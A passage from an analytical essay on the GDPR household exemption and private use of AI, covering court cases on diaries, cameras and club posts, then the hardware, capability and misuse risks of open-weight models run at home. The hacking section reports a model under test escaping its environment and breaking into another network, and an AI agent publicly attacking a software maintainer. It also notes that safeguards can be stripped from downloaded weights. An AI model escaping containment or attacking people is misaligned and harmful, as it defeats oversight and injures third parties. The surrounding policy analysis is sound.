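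The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Ittihadieh*, although Steyn relied on it. Directors of a management company were acting privately when they discussed a hostile neighbour, but Cameron was not when he told his children's godfathers about threats to his family. The best explanation is the source of the information, since the directors' business was the building they lived in, whereas Cameron's recordings began as records of his trade. This distinction is workable, but it has little to do with why he shared the recordings or the harm that sharing them could do.

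Cameron's barrister had argued that if any connection with work were enough to lose the exemption, it would not cover even a message to a spouse about an upsetting day in the office. Steyn agreed that the exemption must leave room for such conversations, but she did not accept that sharing a client's recorded data was comparable. On this reasoning, the diarist from the opening example could probably still write about her colleague's drinking, but a recording of him in a work meeting would be riskier.

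### Two outcomes in one club dispute

*Phillips v Oloffs*, in the High Court, was a more straightforward case about audiences. A former Commodore of Greenwich Yacht Club kept a Dutch barge there. Another member accused him of paying preferential mooring rates, although an independent investigation had found the allegation unfounded. The member pursued it in emails, on WhatsApp and Facebook, on posters and on a campaign website about what he called "barge-gate". The former Commodore sued for harassment, breach of confidence, misuse of private information and breach of the UK GDPR. RPC's *Take 10* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that on 17 July 2026 Mrs Justice Hill ruled for the defendant on the first three claims without a full trial.

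On data protection, she held that the household exemption covered the defendant's posts in the WhatsApp and Facebook groups but not his website. She found that the groups were "entirely internal to the private members of the Club", as quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' blog post *The extent of the purely personal and household carve-out*. The website was not exempt because it was open to an indefinite number of people, as Lindqvist's pages had been. 5 Essex Chambers' barristers' bulletin *Data law not always plain sailing* (2026) describes it as an amateur WordPress site with a handful of visitors.

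This partly answers the question of medium-sized audiences. A closed group can be exempt even if it includes people outside the writer's family and friends, and even if its members use it to argue about how a club is run. The rule is fairly easy to follow, since most people know whether a page is open to everyone.

The audience test fits the harm less well, because it does not protect someone whose social life is entirely inside the group. The claimant's reputation depended mainly on what other members thought of him, and those members were in the exempt groups. The few strangers who came across the website probably mattered much less to him.

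5 Essex Chambers contrasts the yacht-club case with *Harrison v Cameron*, which it describes as a case about sharing a recording with business contacts. But Steyn also refused the exemption for the recordings Cameron sent to his relatives and friends, so the two decisions are harder to reconcile than that description suggests. They may still be consistent, because the yacht-club dispute had no connection with the defendant's work. Even so, a message to one friend can fall outside the exemption while a post to an entire club falls within it.

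The claimant's remaining claim, about the website, may be stopped as an abuse of process, which English courts can do when too little is at stake to justify a trial. Hill thought this applied here. The bulletin calls that view provisional, while Information Rights and Wrongs describes it as a ruling, subject to further submissions from the parties. Either way, a person can legally be a controller for an activity that a court considers too minor to justify a trial.

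### The grandmother's photograph

A Dutch court took a stricter view of social media in May 2020. A woman had posted pictures of her grandchildren on Facebook and Pinterest. Her daughter, the children's mother, who had not spoken to her for years, asked the Gelderland district court to order the pictures' removal. According to *Privacy rights and social media* (2020), a post on the intellectual-property law blog The IPKat, the grandmother took down all but one. She asked to keep that picture online, which showed a grandson who had lived with her for seven years.

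The court accepted that a picture on a social media page might be exempt. But it had not been established that the grandmother's pages were closed to the public, and it was unclear whether the picture could be found through Google. The court added that other people might download and spread pictures from Facebook. Dutch law then required the consent of the boy's legal guardians, which his parents had refused. The court ordered the grandmother to remove the picture. According to ComplyCloud, a compliance company, the penalty for disobeying was €50 a day, up to €1,000.

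An expert quoted in the BBC's *Grandmother ordered to delete Facebook photos under GDPR* thought the ruling reflected the CJEU's long-standing position. That is true for open pages, but the ruling also raised the risk of downloading, which exists in closed groups too. If that risk were enough to rule out the exemption, hardly anything on a social network would be exempt, not even the Facebook posts that Hill later accepted in London.

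The IPKat suggests that the court could have ordered the grandmother to close her pages to the public instead of removing the picture. That would have addressed any concern about an unlimited audience and let her keep a picture that expressed her bond with the boy. The post notes that the European Court of Human Rights treats the relationship between grandparents and grandchildren as part of family life. The Dutch court weighed none of this. Its decision was brief because these were preliminary proceedings, but it shows how an exemption that applies either fully or not at all can encourage equally absolute orders.

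### Home cameras, dashcams and camera glasses

The Latvian and Austrian statutes that van de Sloot compares would treat Woodard's cameras differently. Latvia exempts home cameras unless they monitor public space on a large scale, so a doorbell camera that films a few metres of pavement should easily qualify. The driveway camera might also have qualified, even though it was the one that watched Fairhurst's gate and garden, because a shared driveway is hardly large-scale public space. Austria's conditions for private cameras are closer to the English judge's approach to Woodard.

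Latvia's approach exempts many harmless owners and reduces its regulator's workload, but Fairhurst would have been worse off under it. Latvia's dashcam rule has a better safeguard because the law applies once a driver discloses the footage, when other people are more likely to be harmed.

Camera glasses combine the problems of these devices. The Dutch guidelines on jacket cameras would seem to exempt a wearer who keeps the images private, but on a literal reading of Ryneš, the wearer loses the exemption on stepping into the street. Posting the footage on a public web page would end the exemption under either approach.

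A wearer outside the exemption would need a justification, and Woodard's probably would not work. His doorbell video was lawful because it protected his home and caught passers-by incidentally. Glasses point at whoever the wearer is looking at, often from a metre away, and are worn in other people's homes. The judge's objection to Woodard's microphones is stronger for glasses that record sound, because people can easily mistake them for ordinary glasses. A wearer who gets friends' agreement before recording them is in a much better position than one who records strangers on a train.

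### Where other countries draw the line

Several countries outside Europe exempt private individuals more broadly. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 excludes data that an individual processes for any personal or domestic purpose. It omits the word "purely", which was decisive in Cameron's case, and defines the exemption by purpose, whereas EU law defines it by activity. It also excludes data that people have made public about themselves, which the CJEU refused to do in Satamedia. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 bases its exemption on the capacity in which the individual acts.

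Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, mainly covers organisations engaged in commercial activity. Australia's Privacy Act 1988 exempts individuals who act outside a business, and the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act covers people and companies that do business in the state. Most private individuals therefore fall outside these laws, whether or not their activity is personal. The table applies each law to the yacht-club website. Apart from the UK entry, the results are inferences from the statutes' wording.

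| Law | Test for an individual | The yacht-club website |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Purely personal or household activity | Covered, because anyone could open it |
| India | Any personal or domestic purpose | Unclear, because a personal purpose may be enough |
| Singapore | Acting in a personal or domestic capacity | Probably exempt |
| Canada (federal) | Personal or domestic purposes only; the Act mainly covers commercial activity | Probably outside the law |
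| Australia | Acting outside a business, or handling personal, family or household affairs | Outside the privacy principles, but open to a separate privacy claim |
| Texas | Not doing business, or purely personal or household activity | Outside the law |

A business test is easier to apply than the European one because courts don't have to estimate how many people could read a website or decide whether a camera under the eaves captures a footpath. But it also removes data-protection rights in the cases in this section, where one private person harmed another. Under a business test, Fairhurst would have had to rely on harassment law, which requires much worse behaviour than putting up an intrusive camera.

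Australia has partly filled that gap. Since June 2025, people there have been able to sue individuals as well as companies for serious invasions of privacy. The claim covers intrusion and misuse of information, but only if the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. This spares private individuals the routine duties of a controller and still gives victims of serious intrusions a remedy. It is a plausible alternative to widening or narrowing the household exemption, although victims have to find out what happened and pay for a lawsuit.

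### Why authorities seldom act

No regulator brought any of the four British cases or the Dutch one. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took part only in the *Ittihadieh* appeal, as an intervener. Regulators sometimes act against individuals, as they did against Ryneš and Buivids, but they cannot see a recording on a private phone and usually learn of one only if somebody complains.

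Friends and relatives who get on well rarely report each other, so complaints are not a representative sample and tend to come after a relationship has broken down. Harrison used data-protection law especially aggressively. Steyn accepted that the company could reasonably regard his solicitors' letters to its employees as intimidating, and that it could protect people from litigation that went beyond their data-protection liabilities. A regulator that took up every household complaint would risk being drawn into family and neighbourhood feuds.

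The GDPR's duties also fit households poorly. Urquhart and Chen (2020), in *On the Principle of Accountability*, call householders who lose the exemption "domestic data controllers". They imagine a teenager asking his father to erase footage from the family's smart camera, and a grandfather asking his daughter what the smart fridge has recorded about his diet. They concede that such requests may seem far-fetched, but argue that the narrowing of the exemption makes them more likely. A controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, but the guidance on how to do so mostly covers staff training, internal audits and data-protection officers, which is little help to a father handling his son's request.

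Official advice may not reach people either. Woodard testified that he had asked the ICO whether he could register as a controller and was told he could not because his house was a domestic dwelling. The judge called this advice extremely surprising and, in general, did not consider him a truthful witness. Victims also have difficulty seeking criminal enforcement. In certain circumstances, it is an offence in the UK to obtain or retain personal data without the controller's consent, and the ICO normally prosecutes it. But Information Rights and Wrongs' *Why is the ICO so quiet about prosecutions?* criticises the ICO because its website appears to give no information about how to report such an offence.

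The formal penalties in these cases are small, and the grandmother risked at most €1,000. Legal fees were probably the larger expense, since Woodard went through a two-day trial and Cameron's case reached the High Court. In practice, the risk that someone they have recorded or written about will find out and sue therefore deters individuals more than a regulator's fine does.

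## What can one person run at home, and what harm can follow?

People can complain about an AI model only if they know that somebody has used it on them, and outsiders can see very little of what a model does on a private computer. How much this matters depends on what such a model can do. The main limit is memory, because a model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit into fast memory, which on most home computers is the memory on the graphics card.

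### How much memory a model needs

The parameters take up a predictable amount of space:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, a common format for publishing models, the parameters take up 54 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has only 32 GB of memory. Users can make the model fit by rounding every parameter to about 4 bits, which is called quantization. This shrinks the model to about 13.5 GB but reduces its accuracy somewhat.

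A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated the full requirement using a slightly higher figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter. On its assumptions, a 27-billion-parameter model needs 14.6 GB for the parameters, about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 2 GB for supporting software. The total is just under the 24 GB on the previous top card, the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.

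Longer texts need more working memory. Epoch puts it at about 16 GB for 20,000 tokens, at which point the 27-billion-parameter model no longer quite fits on the newer card. Ten years of diary entries would probably be much longer than that, so the diarist from the opening example would have to give the model her file in pieces or use software that compresses the working memory.

The largest open-weight models are far too large for any single card. The table applies the formula to Qwen and three bigger models. The sizes of the first three models come from the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026), and the size of Kimi K3 comes from the investor Tunguz (2026).

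| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 32 GB cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 3,400 GB | 850 GB | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 44 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out working memory. An owner can also keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

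Graphics card prices have risen steeply. The RTX 5090 had a list price of $1,999 in 2025, but by August 2026 Windows Central could find none at the retailer Newegg for less than $4,799.99. In November the cheapest air-cooled models cost at least three times the list price, or about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Athow (2026), in *The cheapest RTX 5090 PC this Black Friday is somehow $8,299*, found a complete computer that cost barely more than the card alone. Cheaper cards have also gone up, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports an overall rise of 35% in three months.

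At those prices, one person can run Qwen 3.8 27B for about the cost of a used car. The 44 cards for Kimi K3 would cost more than $260,000, not including the rest of the hardware. Nobody would sensibly build a home machine that way, but the total shows that being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it.

A private user may not need a new graphics card. Some laptops let the graphics processor use the machine's main memory, and quantized models of around 30 billion parameters run on a MacBook. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. It reports that the best model's score on a widely used index was 4.7 times as high in May 2026 as in May 2024, on unchanged hardware. The points on such an index are not equal units, so this does not mean the model was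 4.7 times as capable. Still, someone who bought that laptop in 2024 has been able to get a much better model every few months without spending anything more.

### How far home models are behind

Epoch's August 2025 estimate is the most direct comparison between home models and the frontier (the best models of any kind). Epoch took the strongest models that fit on one top gaming card and measured how long ago the frontier had reached the same level. The average lag was about six months on a composite index and seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. It was twelve months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warned that the lag in real use may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

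Small models have improved quickly since then. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B matched the medium setting of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of the previous August. In August 2026 its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 52, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are 28 and 63 times its size. Willison called this "truly astonishing". Osman, whose company works on local AI, forecast in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a single RTX 5090 would run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. Qwen 3.8 27B had almost reached that level by August, at least on this one index.

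The index obscures small models' weakness in factual recall, which matters for misuse. On a recall test that penalises wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of −42 and GPT-5 a score of −10. Small models like those people run at home have less room to store facts and are more likely to make them up. They can still reason and use tools well, and Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on tasks that involve acting as an agent.

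The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap for each major release as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

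Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can finish. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private figure deserves more weight because a model may have trained on a public test or on similar material.

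Open-weight models also look weaker when tested on ordinary work. Epoch's staff gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks, the kind the frontier models did best. A hobbyist who reads that a home model is "GPT-5 level" should expect less from it than the label suggests.

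### Three ways of running AI privately

People often say an AI "runs at home" when only part of it does. The diarist could set up her model in three ways, which involve outside companies to different degrees.

A **local model** runs entirely on the user's own computer. A **local agent that calls a company's model** opens files and sends emails from the user's laptop, but it sends text to the company's servers whenever it uses the model to make a decision. With **rented computing power**, the user pays for time on a server in a data centre and loads an open-weight model onto it.

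| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | The user | Nobody |
| Local agent calling a company's model | The user and the company | The company |
| Rented computing power | The user, and the server firm if it inspects the machine | The server firm |

A user can switch between a local model and an online one in a minute. Sagrista, in *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, describes using one open-source agent for research and connecting it either to a model on a gaming laptop or to DeepSeek V4 Flash through an online service. The agent looks the same to its owner either way, but with the online service its requests leave the house, so extracts from a diary that supposedly "never leaves the laptop" may be sent to a data centre. DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, so open weights do not guarantee private use.

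Few people can buy a dozen RTX 5090s, but a person who wants to run one of the largest open-weight models for an afternoon can rent the hardware. The server firm knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it may not know what they use it for. It therefore has less oversight than a model company, but more than anyone has over a model run on a laptop.

### What goes missing without a company

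A company that runs a model for its customers has four ways of dealing with misuse.

- **Usage logs.** The company can keep a record of prompts and replies, look for patterns in it and produce it if a court asks. A local model's record, if there is one, sits on the user's own disk, where the user can delete it.
- **Account bans.** The company can close the account of someone who is running a scam. They may open another, but they lose time and risk giving themselves away.
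- **Output filters.** The company can run separate software that checks requests and replies and blocks some of them, whatever the model itself would have answered.
- **Updates.** If researchers find a way to trick the model, the company can change it for every customer at once. A downloaded copy stays as it was until its owner replaces it.

The model's own training to refuse harmful requests comes with the download. But the UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that anyone who has the weights can remove such safeguards, and that the developer cannot recall the model.

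All four measures involve somebody watching, and many people choose local models to avoid being watched. AISI lists private hosting among the real benefits of open weights. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. A local model is in one respect the safest arrangement for the diarist's sister, because no company receives an account of her illness or can leak it. But nobody except the diarist could tell her what the model has done with that account.

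### Hacking

Cybercrime has the best measurements of what open-weight models can do, mainly because testers can run an attack against a practice target and see whether it works.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested a weakness in how open-source software is repaired. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code some time before users receive the update, and during that gap anyone can read a fix and work out what it repairs. Lee gave the published fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. One was a web page that let an attacker take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it.

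That is about a sixth of the price of the graphics card, so a determined individual could afford it, but might not have the hardware to do it at home. GLM-5.2, the previous version, needs a dozen top gaming cards. If GLM-5.3 is of similar size, somebody repeating the experiment would almost certainly rent the computing power or use a hosted copy.

Two groups have compared the hacking ability of open-weight and frontier models. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models released in March and April. From this, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap was six to seven months. The leading closed models scored 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

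AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. In July 2026 it estimated that downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. The gap had hardly changed since July, but the models an anonymous user could download had become considerably more dangerous because the frontier had advanced so far in the spring.

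These were all tests by researchers. The real attacks in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a US defence contractor that has an interest in the subject, do not fit the picture of a lone hacker with a local model either:

- In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. The attackers used Anthropic's own hosted model.
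- In July 2026, a model under test escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. No private user had asked it to.
- By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous attacks against several government bodies in an Asian country.

The lack of reported cases involving local models is weak evidence either way about whether their private users cause harm. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because the attackers were its customers and their requests passed through its servers. If a criminal uses a local model, no company has anything to report, and investigators may find only the malicious code, which rarely shows what wrote it. Public accounts of AI crime will therefore overrepresent hosted models, whichever kind criminals prefer.

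### Fraud and biology

Hacking tests provide little direct evidence about fraud or biological weapons. The strengths and weaknesses of small models support some predictions about what a home model could contribute to either, but these are not counts of crimes.

A model run at home seems well suited to fraud. A romance scam requires fluent, patient messages in the victim's language, sent to many people over several weeks. It requires little specialist knowledge, and the model's factual errors matter little because the scammer's story is already false. A model that fits on one graphics card can plausibly do most of this. A hosted model could do it better, but the company running it might notice one account sending near-identical romantic messages to two hundred people. For a fraudster, the main attraction of a local model is probably that no company monitors its use.

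Biology is close to the opposite case. A novice who wanted to grow a dangerous organism would need correct details, and would often be unable to tell when a model had made one up. Small models are weakest at factual recall. On the recall test, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 397B scored −30, better than the −42 of its 27-billion-parameter relative but well short of GPT-5. The novice would also need materials, equipment and laboratory practice. So the biological risk from open weights probably depends more on the largest models, running on rented or institutional hardware, than on models people can run at home.

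This could change if small models get better at looking things up. Sagrista finds that they come very close to much larger models when they have the right tools, the most obvious being web search. The facts would then come from the web, and the model would add only the ability to find and combine them. The main disagreement about open-weight models is over how much that ability helps someone with bad intentions.

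Private individuals can cause some harm with AI without hacking or expertise. People have used it to make sexual images of others, and one AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer.

### What does an open-weight model add?

Defenders of open weights usually argue from marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what the same person could already do with a search engine or a hosted model. If a criminal could have found the same instructions online, they say, publishing the model has changed little, and restricting it would hurt honest users for almost no gain.

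The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applied this argument to hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some commentators warned about criminals obtaining such a model. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that would be "an actual disaster". A few months later, Lambert judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the same level. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

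After a rush of disclosures of critical security flaws in widely used software, which people in the industry called "Black October", Lambert revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He mostly stood by it but admitted he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software. He also uses the Firefox experiment to show why a flaw is not yet a disaster, because the attacker still has to set up a malicious page, get people to visit it, and do something with the stolen files.

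Lambert is right that several things must go wrong before a flaw turns into serious harm, and he made a prediction that could fail, which is unusual in this debate. But a month is a short time to look for the effects of a new hacking tool, since victims can take longer than that to discover a break-in. His comparison with Mythos was also generous to GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index against 165 for Mythos Preview, so the experiment he described had not quite taken place. Black October does not prove him wrong either, because defenders are often the first to find the flaws that are disclosed, and a wave of disclosures does not show that open-weight models caused it.

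More generally, comparing an open-weight model with what people already have can understate what it adds. The company behind a hosted model can refuse a request or ban the user, so an equally capable open-weight model adds nothing only if the criminal could have used the hosted one undisturbed. Some criminals can, as the espionage campaign shows, at least until Anthropic noticed, but a careless beginner is much less likely to.

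The baseline for measuring marginal risk also shifts with every release, because each new open-weight model is compared with the last one, which can never be withdrawn. Each model looks like a small addition, so a series of releases could add a great deal of risk even though each one passed a marginal-risk test. A fairer test would use a fixed baseline, such as what a person without technical training could do in 2024, but it would be little help in judging whether any particular release was a mistake.

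The gap between open and closed models gives defenders some time. If an ability appears in hosted models six months before anyone can download it, software companies can use those months to find and fix the flaws it exposes, which is why AISI treats the gap as advance notice. This notice helps less when people are slow to update their computers, and the Firefox result suggests that the fixes can help a quick attacker.

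In hacking and biology, then, the greatest danger does not yet come from private homes, because the models that worry security researchers most are too large to run there. People who use those models will usually rent computing power from a company that regulators can find. Home models matter more for harms such as fraud and harassment, which take little expertise and which a company monitoring use might have stopped. They are also already good enough to sort the diarist's ten years of entries into profiles of her sister, her colleague and her neighbours. The task is long and requires a fair command of language, but the models' poor recall of general knowledge hardly matters because the facts are all in the file.

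## Does the exemption cover someone who uses AI on other people's data?

The household exemption probably covers most private uses of AI, including some that the people affected would find very intrusive. This is a prediction, because none of the CJEU's five main rulings on the exemption concerned AI. The court refused the exemption in all five, and Urquhart and Chen attribute that strictness to the risk of leaving the people affected without protection. The argument that AI users are exempt therefore rests mainly on Recital 18 and on what regulators have told the public.

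### Sorting an inbox

Suppose the diarist asks a local model to sort her email by sender and urgency. The exemption almost certainly applies, even though the inbox is full of other people's data. Recital 18 lists correspondence, the senders wrote to her, and nobody else sees the result. Using software doesn't change this, because the GDPR mostly covers automated processing and the exemption would be nearly useless if it excluded automation. *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025), a review of research on AI tools that help people make privacy decisions, takes the same view of assistants that people use for private purposes on their own devices or on servers they control.

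The main doubt is whether the exemption covers data connected with work. In *Harrison v Cameron*, the High Court refused the exemption for recordings of business calls, even those Cameron had sent to relatives. A self-employed gardener who runs a model over an inbox containing clients' messages would probably lose the exemption for those messages. It is less clear whether he would also lose it for private messages that the model sorts in the same run. He could avoid the question by keeping a separate account for work.

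If the diarist connects the inbox to a company's cloud model instead, her own legal position barely changes. The recital mentions online activity, and sharing the emails with one company doesn't make them available to an indefinite number of people. But the company now holds her sister's emails, and her sister may want to know what it is doing with them.

*Data subjects as controllers*, by Moerel and Storm, explains why there might be nobody who has to tell her. Hamburg's data-protection authority has argued that language models do not store personal data, and that whoever deploys a chatbot should handle requests about its inputs and outputs. That makes sense when a bank deploys the chatbot for its customers, but a consumer who uses one directly could count as the responsible party and would then usually be exempt.

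Moerel and Storm, both lawyers, reject this result because consumers have no real influence over how a chatbot works. They cite a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which found in 2024 that a company should not use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for their inputs. If those inputs become part of the model, OpenAI remains responsible for them.

This is convincing for a company that uses the inputs for its own purposes, such as training. It is less helpful when a company runs the model only on the user's instructions and keeps nothing, because that company is probably a processor. The campaign group noyb reads Recital 18 as keeping processors under the GDPR even when their customers are exempt. But the sister's right to see her emails applies against the controller, who here would be the exempt diarist.

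### When no company runs the model

Under the last sentence of Recital 18, reproduced in The DPO Centre's *Recital 18*, the GDPR still applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for private processing. That sentence does not make every supplier a controller or processor.

The EDPB has applied the rule to cars and smart glasses. Its guidelines on connected vehicles do not cover a driver who enters data into the dashboard for their own use, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Connected Vehicles following Public Consultation*. But the law firm Houthoff notes that manufacturers and developers keep their obligations. In a text on smart glasses that Europrivacy has republished, the Board says that someone who films their family is exempt, but that the producer and the provider of any linked app cannot pass their duties to the wearer.

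These products often send data to a company after the sale, but a downloaded model need not send any. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, a training text for data-protection professionals, describes two ways a developer can share responsibility for how others use its system. The developer may be a joint controller if it helps decide the purpose of that use, or a processor if it runs the system as a service. A developer that only publishes a model's weights does neither, though it is still responsible for any personal data it used in training.

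If the diarist rents computing power instead, she still decides what to do with the data, but the server firm stores and processes it for her and is therefore probably a processor. The sister would at least be protected by the firm's legal duty to keep the data secure.

Regulators generally encourage local processing. EDPB (2026), a summary of the vehicle guidelines, advises designers to keep users in control of their data by processing it inside the car where possible. Houthoff gives the example of insurance priced by driving behaviour, where the car can calculate a score and the insurer never needs the raw location data. The advice is good when the data is about the user, but the case for it is weaker when the data is about someone else, such as the user's sister, because local processing leaves her with no company to turn to.

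### A profile of a neighbour or a date

In the third case, the diarist asks a model to search the web for everything about a new neighbour, or about a man she is meeting on Friday, and to write a profile. The Dutch data-protection authority's guidance on scraping, the automated collection and storage of information from websites, comes close to addressing this case. Under *Richtlijnen scraping door private organisaties en particulieren* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), the GDPR does not apply to private individuals who scrape personal data from open sources if they use the results only privately, which can include sharing them with a limited group such as family or friends. The same applies to hobby projects, provided that the hobbyist has no commercial aim and does not publish the data, for example in a public repository on GitHub.

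Under this guidance, both profiles are exempt. But in the same document, the authority explains that scraping is risky because a scraper can quickly collect a great deal about many aspects of a person's life, some of it sensitive, and the person often does not know and can do little to stop it. The authority also warns readers not to interpret exceptions to the GDPR broadly. It distinguishes a scraper from an ordinary search engine because the scraper stores what it finds in a database for later use, yet it allows private individuals to store scraped data in this way.

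The legal doubt comes from the Ryneš case, in which a man's home camera fell outside the exemption because it filmed a public space, although only he could see the footage. A model that checks a neighbour's social media every morning and adds what it finds to a file is fairly comparable. A court that wanted to protect the neighbour could treat the open web as a public space, but that would extend a ruling about a camera filming a footpath. The court would also have difficulty explaining why looking someone up once in a search engine is different.

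A single check on a date is therefore very likely to be exempt, and most people would think it sensible, particularly for someone meeting a stranger alone. Continuous monitoring is much more doubtful. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) do not help with either case, because they deal with private-sector organisations that scrape data to train AI rather than with individuals compiling a file on one person.

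### A copy of a former partner

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose someone fine-tunes a local model on years of messages from a former partner so that it replies in her style, fine-tunes a speech model on her voice notes, and shows the results to nobody.

He probably keeps the exemption. The messages are correspondence, they came from his own private life, and he is the only audience. The best argument against him is that the relationship has ended, so a model of her is no longer part of any private life they share, but people are plainly allowed to keep old letters. The Working Party's factors, which included possible harm, might also count against him, but they are not in the GDPR.

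The Council of Europe's explanation of its modernised treaty suggests a different answer, because it describes exempt activities as ones that do not significantly impinge on other people's personal sphere. A machine that speaks in a particular woman's voice whenever her former partner wants is a serious intrusion, even if she never hears it. The text of the EU's exemption has no such condition.

If he lost the exemption, she could object and ask him to erase her data, but she would first have to find out that the fine-tuned model existed. Deleting the original messages would not be enough, because the model could still reproduce what it had learned from them. In practice, he would probably have to delete the model as well.

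### Is keeping a model at home processing in itself?

An ordinary downloaded model may also contain personal data, since developers train models on vast amounts of text about real people. If it does, anyone who keeps a copy on a laptop is processing personal data, even without running the model, because storage counts as processing.

European regulators have disagreed about this. Moerel and Storm report that the Danish authority, like Hamburg's, held that a model is only the result of processing personal data and is not personal data itself. In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the EDPB rejected that as a general rule. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if two probabilities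 are insignificant:

- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that somebody could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. These depend on the training data, the time and cost involved, the available technology and how the developer released the model. Some models cannot be anonymous because of their purpose. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic their voice. The speech model of the former partner is therefore personal data, and the model trained on her messages almost certainly is too.

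It is uncertain whether a general-purpose open-weight model counts as anonymous, but the test is harder to pass than for a model that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB notes that an unknown number of people may try to extract data from a public model by unknown methods, and that resisting known attacks in tests is evidence only about those attacks. A model that seemed anonymous on release could therefore turn out to contain personal data two years later because researchers found a better way to extract it, even though the user's copy has not changed.

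Keeping a model at home may well count as processing personal data, but this has almost no practical effect for a private user, because the exemption should cover a copy kept for personal use. It should apply even though the strangers in the training data have nothing to do with the user's private life. The same is true of the people in a downloaded newspaper archive, and it would be absurd to give every reader of one the duties of a controller.

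The question matters more once the exemption ends. If the former partner uploads the voice model to a public website, he is publishing her personal data. The problem is less obvious for a freelance translator who uses an open-weight model for clients. Under Opinion 28/2024, a controller who deploys someone else's model that still contains personal data should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The assessment can be less detailed when the risks are low. A translator could hardly do more than read the developer's documentation and check whether a court or regulator had found an infringement.

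### An agent that writes to people

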